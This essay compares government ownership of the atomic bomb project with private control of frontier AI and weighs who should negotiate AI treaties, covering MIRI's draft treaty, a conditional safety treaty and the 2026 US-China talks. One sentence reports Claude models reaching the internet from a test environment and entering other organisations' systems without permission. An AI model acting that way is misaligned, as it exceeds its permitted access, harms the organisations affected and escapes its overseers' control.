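# Private control of frontier AI and who takes part in governance negotiations

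## From a government bomb project to private AI companies

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Among them are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Governments have discussed common limits on these systems since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, but nearly everything they have adopted at the global level is non-binding, as the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. A binding agreement would raise the difficult question of who has to take part. Only governments sign treaties, but companies own the technology and often run it on chips and in data centres that belong to other companies, with funding from shareholders in many countries.

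Many proposals for global AI rules borrow from nuclear arms control, and a popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world. But a government built and owned the atomic bomb, which made bargaining over it simpler.

### Who owned the bomb

The Manhattan Project was the U.S. programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it through the Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the district worked in many ways like any large construction company, buying sites, awarding contracts, hiring people and ordering materials. It also had powers that no construction company has. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* records that the federal government used eminent domain to take the land for the three main sites,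 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico, and that some residents had 30 days to leave.

According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*, the workforce peaked at 130,000 people, and the project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war. That is very roughly $40 billion in today's money. More than four fifths of the spending went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the enriched uranium and the plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4 percent. Whoever controlled the production plants more or less controlled the bomb, and the legal schemes of the next few years all started from that premise.

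The government did not have the engineers to build those plants, so it hired companies. The best documented case is DuPont, the chemicals and explosives firm that designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, Groves told the firm's officials in October 1942 that the job was beyond any other company and that the outcome of the war might well depend on their answer. DuPont hesitated, and its engineers spent a week reviewing the research. They concluded that regular production in 1945 might be possible if every assumption turned out favourably, but that the odds were poor.

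DuPont took the job anyway, on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the government paid all the costs plus an agreed fee. Critics had called the company a merchant of death after the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid the accusation again, so they set the fee at one dollar. Any profit and all patents went to the government. In return, the government covered the company against losses and liabilities.

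Although DuPont had no stake in the result, it insisted on complete control of the work, and the Chicago scientists who had worked out the process ended up in a subordinate role. DuPont could also leave, and in September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement. The Secretary of War pleaded with the company to stay, but it declined, and General Electric took over at Hanford in 1946. The government could change contractors because it owned the reactors, the plutonium and the patents.

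DuPont returned in 1950 to build the hydrogen bomb plant on the same terms, for another dollar. Time's *How to Make a Buck* mentions a letter in which the company's president told its 122,000 stockholders about "new production facilities for atomic materials". Those stockholders had almost no financial stake in the bomb, since an agreement between Washington and Moscow to scrap every weapon would have cost them a dollar or two in total.

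### What state ownership did for diplomacy

Because the U.S. government owned every important part of the bomb project, it could offer all of them in negotiations. In March 1946 a group of U.S. officials and advisers produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, the report proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and thorium mining worldwide and oversee nuclear research and production. The financier Bernard Baruch turned the report into a formal American offer at the United Nations that June.

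In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) asked for an authority with "managerial control or ownership" of every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and with the power to license and inspect the rest. No veto in the Security Council would protect violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Baruch barely mentioned companies in the speech. He said that outside the dangerous activities, the authority should interfere as little as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships".

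His argument about inspection bears most on AI. If only the authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, then a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands is evidence of a violation, and inspectors need not go inside and work out what the owner intends. This simplifies verification (checking that those bound by an agreement keep it), but only if the dangerous activity has no ordinary commercial use. A large data centre full of AI chips in private hands is a normal business, so an inspector can learn very little from its existence.

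The plan failed. Smith (1946), cabling from the U.S. embassy in Moscow, reported within days a Soviet counter-proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. State ownership made a sweeping offer possible, but the two states still could not agree. That should temper any claim that private ownership is the main obstacle to an AI treaty.

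In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Except for small research facilities, private persons could not own such plants or produce the material. Congress revoked patents useful only for making weapons or fissionable material and promised their holders compensation. Contractors could still run the government's plants, but they had to accept frequent inspection and could not subcontract without permission. The law "created a virtual government monopoly", according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

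Section 8 of the Act also provides that if the United States later makes a treaty or an approved international agreement on atomic energy, any conflicting part of the Act or action of the Commission loses its force. In 1946, the government could have carried out such a treaty almost immediately after signing it, because it also owned the factories.

Congress began to end the monopoly in 1954, when it rewrote the Act to let private companies own and operate reactors under licence. Ten years later it let them own the fuel as well, but the government kept its monopoly on weapons. By 1968, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature, a commercial nuclear industry was selling reactors abroad and had substantial money at stake. Only states, not companies, are parties to the treaty. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA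 inspection, and each government must require plant owners on its territory to admit the inspectors.

### The same five points for AI

The AI industry grew up the other way round. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, compares it with the internet, which began as a U.S. Defense Department project. Companies arrived later and built on protocols that public agencies had designed, so the state kept hold of some of the levers. With large language models, private laboratories used private capital to build the foundations themselves. Kim's worry is that a government outside that process loses sight of where the technology is heading, quite apart from losing influence over it. (The laboratories do not fully know where it is heading either, she adds, since they scale their models up and then see what the models can do.)

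Four groups now hold what the U.S. government held in 1946.

Developers train the frontier models. They decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

Chip makers design or manufacture AI chips, or supply the machines and memory needed to make them. For example, Nvidia designs chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC needs.

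Cloud providers own data centres and rent out their computing power, or compute for short. Amazon and Microsoft are two of the largest.

Equity holders own parts of all these companies. They include founders, employees, investment funds, other companies and some states.

One company can play several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips, rents out compute, and owns part of Anthropic, which is both a competitor and a compute customer. This makes it hard to predict which side Google would take in a negotiation about limits on AI.

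The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) writes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that frontier AI companies' capital requirements are soaring into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Manhattan Project cost tens of billions in today's prices. Private investors have so far been willing to fund the AI companies.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–46 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The U.S. government: $2.2 billion by the end of the war | Mostly private investors and the technology companies themselves, with capital needs that Bostrom puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
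| Who owns the result | The government, patents included | The developer, which holds the trained model as private property |
| Who holds the expertise | University scientists, and the engineers of contractors such as DuPont | Mostly the developers: Kim cites a Stanford count in which nearly 90 percent of notable models released in 2024 came from industry |
| Who supplies the inputs | Government-owned plants, which made the uranium and plutonium | Chip makers and cloud providers, on commercial terms |
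| Who profits | Contractors took a fee at most (DuPont's was one dollar) | Equity holders and suppliers, with governments collecting tax |

The Stanford figure is a count of models. It does not directly show which are the most capable or who paid for the earlier research behind them, but it is consistent with Bostrom's observation that no national government or international organisation was publicly known to be running a frontier project in 2025.

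The last row probably matters most for an agreement. In 1946 almost nobody's savings depended on whether the United States kept making bombs. A limit on frontier AI would affect companies whose value depends on expected growth, and everyone who owns their shares.

### Seats, vetoes and the reach of a treaty

From here on, "seat" means any recognised role in a negotiation. The strongest seat belongs to a party, which is a state that a treaty legally binds. A company cannot be a party under the ordinary law of treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1969 sets out that law and defines a treaty, for its purposes, as an agreement between states.

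A company can still sign a separate commitment alongside any government agreement. Sixteen AI companies did this at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when they promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Such a promise is voluntary unless a law or contract later makes it binding. A company can also lend people to a national delegation, where they advise and the government decides. Or it can send observers, who may listen and sometimes speak, as business associations do at UN climate conferences.

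Advisers can have a good deal of influence even when their employers have no formal standing. Three of the five consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report came from industry (Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone), but nobody considered Monsanto a participant in nuclear diplomacy.

A practical veto is the power to make an agreement fail by withholding cooperation, with or without a seat in the negotiations. A small state with no AI industry can be a party to a treaty and lack this power. Suppose several governments agree that no one may train a model above a certain size without passing safety tests. They would need honest test results from developers, and they would probably need sales records from chip makers and usage records from cloud providers to catch anyone who trained in secret. A company that held the only good records could make the agreement fail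 by withholding them, even if it took no part in the negotiations. Whether it could keep withholding them once its own government made a serious effort to get them depends on how much domestic law can force it to hand over.

A treaty normally binds a company only through domestic law. A state that joins a treaty promises that certain things will or will not happen on its territory. It then passes a statute, or uses an existing one, to give an agency the power to license, inspect and punish. If a company breaks the rules, the other parties take the matter up with the company's government, which cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse. For example, a private reactor operator in Japan admits IAEA inspectors because Japan is a party to the treaty and Japanese law requires the operator to cooperate.

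Most of the domestic law this would require does not yet exist for AI. The wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024, reflects this gap. As Chesterman notes, the states "commit" to bring their own legislation on digital technology into line with international law by 2030, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. The Compact does not bind the states either, so the difference is as much in tone as in law. Still, it fairly reflects the position of companies, which the Compact mentions without placing any enforceable obligations on them.

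Hanford was on US soil, where the US government could inspect it. Bostrom suggests that a leading AI company, by contrast, might protect its investors by spreading its data centres over several countries, so that no single government could seize them all. This would presumably also make it harder for any one government to promise other states that the company will behave.

### Where the contrast is overdrawn

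The bomb project was not entirely public and AI development is not entirely private, so the nuclear precedent may still be useful.

The bomb project relied on private companies for skills the Army lacked, and the companies knew this. According to the Department of Energy, when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted DuPont to return in 1950, the company asked for full responsibility for the new reactors and a letter from President Truman confirming that the work mattered to national security. DuPont seems to have wanted the letter to protect its reputation, but it could set conditions because the government needed it. In 1942 DuPont arguably had a practical veto over the plutonium programme, though not over any agreement.

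Later arms control did not depend on governments owning the factories either. Private and usually publicly traded companies, such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, make most advanced U.S. weapons today, and Bostrom lists the ways Washington still controls them. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, restricts what they may share with foreigners, stations its own staff at their plants, can require them to put government orders first, and can block foreign investors. Treaties have also applied to such firms. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a Utah rocket-motor plant owned by Hercules, a private company. But Hercules was making missile motors for the U.S. government, so it had little reason to refuse inspectors its main customer had accepted. Frontier AI companies sell to the general public and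 to businesses around the world, so the U.S. government has less of this leverage over them, though how much less is hard to say.

Governments are more involved in AI than the table suggests. They buy the products, and Chesterman mentions a public dispute in early 2026 between the U.S. Defense Department and Anthropic over military uses of the company's Claude model. Data centres need planning permission and connections to the power grid. Courts protect the companies' property. U.S. export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, keep the most advanced chips from some foreign developers, which also shelters American developers from competition. By Kim's own account, the internet, which supplied much of the training text, began as a public project.

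All of this gives governments leverage over the companies, but Chesterman's examples suggest that they use it unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, although it kept and adapted the controls on chips. By 2026 worries about cybersecurity had led the same administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but on a voluntary basis. A foreign government weighing an American promise about American AI companies would want to know whether the promise would survive the next election, regardless of who owned the models.

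A narrower but still important difference remains in how Washington could carry out a treaty. In 1946 it could have done so by giving orders to its own agency and replacing any contractor that objected. To do the same with frontier AI, it would have to legislate against the interests of companies that own the infrastructure, employ the experts and answer to shareholders.

### Four views and three questions

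People who broadly accept this picture disagree about who should take part in an agreement. Some think governments should negotiate and companies should comply, as in the nuclear treaties. Others think companies hold too many of the practical vetoes for that to work, and should negotiate in their own right. A third group wants governments to take over development, which would return them to roughly their position in 1946. The fourth view, which Bostrom's paper develops, is that the companies should stay private but invite foreign states and the public to buy shares, so that more of the world has a stake in what the companies do.

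Their disagreement depends largely on three questions of fact. Would chip makers and cloud providers help enforce an agreement or resist it? Can companies with shareholders agree to slow down at all? And how have other industries come to support agreements that cost them money, and is AI similar enough for the same methods to work?

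## The view that governments negotiate and companies comply

People who want governments to negotiate and companies to comply can admit that developers and chip makers have vetoes in practice today. They think a government that seriously wanted a company's test results or sales records would eventually get them.

### Why companies would have no seat

Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised each other to stop training models above a certain size. The promise would not cover DeepSeek or any company founded later. None of the three could send inspectors into another's data centres, and if one cheated, the other two could do little except start training again. A state can pass a law that covers every current and future company on its territory, and it can search buildings, fine companies and shut them down. On this view, governments may as well write the agreement, because a government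 will probably have to enforce whatever the companies sign.

A company with a seat in the negotiations would also be bargaining over its own regulation. It would know more about the technology than most of the officials it faced, and strict rules might cost it billions. A leading developer could press for safety tests that it already passes and a smaller rival cannot afford. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a similar worry, that developers who test their own models may have reasons not to design tests that expose the risks. Governments have shut the tobacco industry out of health policy because of this kind of worry. But governments are not neutral either, and a finance minister whose stock market depends on a few AI companies may well argue their case.

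The most practical argument is that companies already work under this arrangement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. A 1951 law lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. When the United States joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, Congress passed a statute requiring American companies to follow it. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. No company was a party to either treaty, though chemical companies were vocal during the negotiations.

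Companies comply less fully with export law. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China despite U.S. controls. A large listed company with lawyers mostly stays within its licence, but a chain of small resellers may not.

### What the MIRI draft would make companies do

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They start from the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's leaders expect it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

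The United States and China would lead the parties and form an Executive Council, which could admit other states later. The Council could make new decisions only if both countries agreed. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. It would accept inspection through a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

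The main limit applies to the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each government would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on its territory. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that amount, so the limit would be well below the frontier. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a company would have to open all its training code and data to the technical body and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. Alibaba and Anthropic would therefore each need approval from the other country's inspectors to train even a fairly modest model. Smaller runs would need no permission. Owners would have to keep all but small clusters of AI chips in monitored buildings.

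A cap on training computation would become less effective over time, because better methods have let developers reach the same capability with about a third of the computation each year. After two years, a training run at the cap would achieve roughly what a run nine times as large achieves today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into better training methods, which is the part of their proposal that would intrude most on companies. Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors inside selected organisations, including former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which they consider few enough to track.

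A confidentiality agreement would no longer stop an employee from reporting a violation, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers who needed it. Any state that kept building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, would risk sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres.

None of this requires the companies' consent, although some provisions protect their property. Chip owners would keep ownership of their chips, even if they had only remote access to them. A government could not obtain a model that someone else had trained without the owner's agreement. If the U.S. government seized private chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

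Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign such an agreement. They also concede that it would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger. Perhaps they would, but the companies would be advising the same leaders with a great deal of money at stake.

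### A treaty that would let training continue

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would require less of companies at first. They reviewed international proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above some amount of training computation. The suggested thresholds differed by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so there was little agreement on how much computation makes a model dangerous.

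Under the proposed treaty, a developer above the threshold could continue development if it passed audits of its model, its security against theft, and its risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries had set up such institutes by early 2025.

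The MIRI draft stops large training runs unless the technical body grants an exception, whereas here they go ahead unless an auditor finds a reason to stop them. Companies would presumably prefer the second, though it would still be quite intrusive. An auditor of risk management might read internal documents and interview staff about their attitudes to safety, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Some tests require access to the model's weights and the ability to retrain it, and one proposal in the review reserves these tests for public auditors with security clearances.

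A national institute may get such deep access only to models that companies in its own country develop, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China would have to rely on an American agency's report about OpenAI, and the United States on a Chinese report about DeepSeek. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, and five organisations shared the work. The MIRI draft deals with this by putting inspectors from both countries in the same building, which is cruder but requires less trust.

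### Whether states still run AI diplomacy

Neither treaty has been put into practice. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examines what governments had done by mid-2025. Natorski concludes that states remain the decisive actors because they control the agenda, the negotiation and how commitments take effect. Companies, researchers and campaigners also take part in many international AI forums, and their roles can seem hard to distinguish from those of governments.

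He drew on public documents, including texts agreed at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe, NATO and a series of summits on military AI. He also observed and took part in some of the debates. This is a reasonable way to find out who leads these meetings, but governments created most of the forums, so they would be expected to lead them. The commitments he describes are also non-binding. His study is fairly good evidence that governments still write the commitments, but it provides little evidence about whether they could make a reluctant developer keep one.

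Natorski follows a standard definition of multilateralism, under which at least three states take part. The most important AI talks of 2026 had two.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a trade truce until 10 January 2027, and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

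In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The U.S. announcement covered a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments could set up a dialogue without agreeing on its name, but a limit on training would need exact definitions in both languages.

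Xi and Trump and their delegations met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Executives have travelled with delegations this year, but officials did the negotiating. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the table. Their departments had helped draft the newest American restrictions on chips.

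The two governments gave different accounts of what the leaders said about AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi proposed that both countries coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese readout, as China Money Network reports it, goes further and describes a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, along with an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

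On the American side, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision an AI system makes, and that such systems should not carry out major military actions on their own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's sentence about human control does not mention the military. A White House readout might have resolved the difference, but the White House had not published one when the Polish station RMF24 covered the meeting in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

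Both accounts support, at most, a shared wish that people should stay in control of AI. Neither describes a limit on training, an inspection or a duty for any company.

Chips were the harder subject. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. China had some leverage too, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Bessent told CNBC that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that the two sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because AI and chip controls were more contentious. According to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted by China Money Network,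 officials in Beijing blame the latest controls on divisions inside the Trump administration, which would mean that even the American government was not quite negotiating as one party.

The path Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty gives a rough measure of how far these talks got. First, the two heads of state would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. Limits would come only after that. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel and made some statements that partly overlapped. Governments did the negotiating, as this view holds, but the talks have not produced anything for companies to comply with, so their compliance is still untested.

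### Whether each government can bind its own developers

Evidence about compliance has to come from what governments do at home. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models, deciding at short notice who could use a private company's products.

Scher and colleagues cite the "deemed exports" rule in American export law as a precedent for the idea. Under that rule, a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner in its own California office, just as if it had shipped the technology abroad.

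The suspension is good evidence that a state can bind a developer quickly. Treaty limits on training would be harder to enforce, because outsiders may never hear of a training run inside a company, whereas customers notice at once when they lose access to a model. The suspension was also politically easy for an American government because it kept American technology away from foreigners. An order that restricted American companies partly for the benefit of other countries would probably meet more resistance in Congress and the courts.

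China would have to be able to do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up that makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba is a shopping and cloud company listed in New York and Hong Kong. All three are private companies, but they operate under a different kind of state control.

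Chinese law provides for Communist Party organisations inside private companies and obliges companies to help the intelligence services. Since 2023, developers of many AI services for the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The government can also act with little warning. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Alibaba accepted the penalty, whereas an American company in that position would very likely have gone to court.

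So Beijing can probably bind its developers at least as firmly as Washington can, and faster, but it is less clear that anyone outside China could tell whether it had. An American developer might sue, lobby Congress or wait for the next president, which makes an American promise less reliable. But the Chinese could also learn a good deal from lawsuits and press leaks about whether the company was obeying. If China ordered DeepSeek to stop, or quietly let it carry on, foreigners would have fewer ways of finding out. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, using their own intelligence services and with full access to whatever the joint body learns.

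Both governments can control a developer before it publishes a model's weights, but the developer's obedience matters little afterwards, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published the weights of major models, as have some American companies. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using models that are already out, and try only to prevent large amounts of further training on them.

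### What governments do not know

The main objection to this view is that governments know too little about frontier AI to write sensible rules or check that companies follow them. For example, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds in the MIRI draft as guesses and say that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Any threshold would also go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues mention a recommendation to revise such thresholds every couple of months, but most treaty bodies take longer than that to arrange a meeting.

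Checking is harder still if the rule concerns what a model can do. A small change in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and some developers claim they get better performance out of their own models than outsiders can. A good score can also be hard to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

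But including the companies in negotiations would not solve all of this, because some of the missing knowledge does not exist. Developers do not know how much training is dangerous either, and they cannot certify their own models as safe. They do have detailed knowledge of their methods, staff and unreleased systems, which a government can try to get in several ways.

One way for governments to gain technical expertise is to hire people who have it. Some already employ people who can examine a frontier model, since the British and American institutes worked together to test OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Scher and colleagues think that frontier development depends on only hundreds of people, and AI companies pay them far more than a civil service normally can. As a precedent for outbidding other employers, they cite the American programme that recruited German rocket engineers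 after the Second World War, which at least shows that a government can find the money when it considers a threat serious enough.

Governments can also compel disclosure. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compelled reports are useful when officials know what to ask for. If they don't, an uncooperative company could submit thousands of pages that omit the most important experiment and still comply with the rule.

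Evaluators who work inside the company would be more likely to hear about that experiment, much as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant learns things that never appear in reports. The MIRI draft provides for such auditors. They would depend on the company for a lot of everyday help, and some would probably hope to work there later, so a government would have to rotate them and pay them properly.

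How much technical expertise a government needs depends on the treaty. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors have to count computation, which mostly means knowing which chips ran and for how long. The conditional treaty requires them to judge whether a model is acceptably safe, so they need to be about as skilled as the developers' own staff. The MIRI draft looks easier to administer, except for its rule that medium-sized training runs may use only methods on an approved list. Most of the people who could choose those methods well currently work for the companies.

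## The view that companies should negotiate in their own right

If a few companies employ most of the people who understand frontier AI, governments could invite those companies to negotiate. Supporters of this view want developers, and perhaps chip makers and cloud providers, to help write an agreement and then sign it themselves. Hardly anyone proposes that companies join a treaty on the same footing as states.

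### What companies would bring

A treaty on frontier AI would regulate decisions that companies make every week. Chesterman points out that "a handful of men" control the main chokepoints, from compute to deployment. A government that negotiates without their companies makes promises about how those companies will behave. It can pass a law to enforce the promises, but that may take two years, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

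Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI incidents, and outsiders depend heavily on what they disclose. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. A company that had no say in an agreement will probably report only what the law requires, whereas one that helped write it might volunteer more.

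Diplomats negotiating without companies might write a rule that doesn't work. Suppose they cap the computation used to train a model. Since about 2024, developers have also improved models' answers by using more computation on each question, so a model trained below the cap might perform as well as one trained above it if its owner has enough chips. A company engineer at the negotiations could point this out, though she might keep quiet if the gap suited her employer.

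The best-known version of the argument is "The AI Power Paradox", which Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI, so he was arguing for a role he might have filled himself. They claim that governments neither understand nor control AI, and that technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they have built. They argue that companies should take part in international summits and sign any agreements on AI, but should not have the same rights as states, because states act for their citizens.

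Bremmer and Suleyman also want the rules to leave no gaps, since one company outside them could release a dangerous model that spreads everywhere. This strengthens the case for including companies, but it also means many companies would have to agree.

One of the institutions they propose is a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would respond when AI threatened to destabilise international politics. They model it on the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the world's banking system. The comparison is a bit awkward for their argument, because no commercial bank is a member of the Financial Stability Board. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies, though banks do talk to their regulators constantly.

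Chesterman describes the same shift of power but does not recommend seats for companies. "Silicon Sovereigns", his 2026 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, argues that the rivalry between the United States and China distracts from a deeper imbalance between public governance and private control. His October review essay makes a similar criticism of a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Maas acknowledges that companies matter, but mostly discusses how they take part in state-run institutions. Chesterman thinks this misses the greatest barrier to coordinated action, which is that power has moved from public to private hands.

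He is most worried that there are no red lines for AI that people could not control or contain, and presumably states would have to draw them. He also notes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. His evidence could support either including the companies in negotiations or keeping them well away from the drafting.

### What a seat might look like

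*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) gives a more detailed design. Bayer, a legal scholar in Budapest, proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation with governments, large AI companies, research institutes and civil society groups as members. At first it would deal only with global catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control. It would leave out human rights, on which the members would disagree. Governments would hold a veto over the basic standards.

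Bayer compares the big technology companies to medieval lords, who held the land and soldiers that a king needed. She argues that the companies already lobby governments in private, and that a formal place in negotiations would bring some of that lobbying into the open. She also thinks companies from countries hostile to each other can agree on technical standards more easily than their governments can, and cites the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes such standards.

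Bayer bases her enforcement proposal on ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN works through private contracts, and anyone who refuses its terms risks being cut off from the internet. Bayer's organisation would keep a central register of APIs, the software connections through which other programs use the most capable models. Companies that provide these APIs would sign a contract with the organisation and could lose their access if they broke it.

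ICANN's power comes from a single directory that nearly everyone's computer relies on. AI has no such directory, and a person who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without anyone else's API. Bayer accepts that the bottleneck would be artificial and that some dangerous systems could get around it. The bottleneck would probably work best against companies that already want to obey the law.

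In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) also treat ICANN as evidence that private groups can govern something internationally for a long time. Kerry, first as an official and later as a lawyer, helped make ICANN's board answer to the internet's users and operators after the U.S. government gave up its role. He and his co-authors prefer many overlapping forums to one central body, and argue that no government can manage AI without working closely with industry and outside experts. But they concede that AI raises far more public policy questions than domain names do, so officials would have to be more involved.

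### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 and now a UN agency, already gives private interests a vote on the treaties it writes about working conditions. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government appoints all four, but it must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations.

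Each delegate votes individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against the government of the same country. A treaty needs two thirds of the votes cast to be adopted. Each government must then put it before its parliament or another competent authority, which may decline to ratify it. Employers in a state that ratifies must obey the resulting national law, even if their delegate voted against the treaty.

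A version for AI would need changes. The ILO's employers' delegates usually speak for associations with thousands of members, so no single company has much influence. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of them are in two countries. An American industry delegate would have to speak for rivals that often disagree, while most other countries would have to send a delegate from a company that only buys AI. This might be an advantage, since customers have different interests from developers and someone should represent them.

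It is less clear who would take the workers' place. Candidates include the AI companies' own employees, people whose jobs AI may replace, and the public at large. Without some counterpart to the workers, a body modeled on the ILO would give business a vote but lack the group that makes that vote acceptable.

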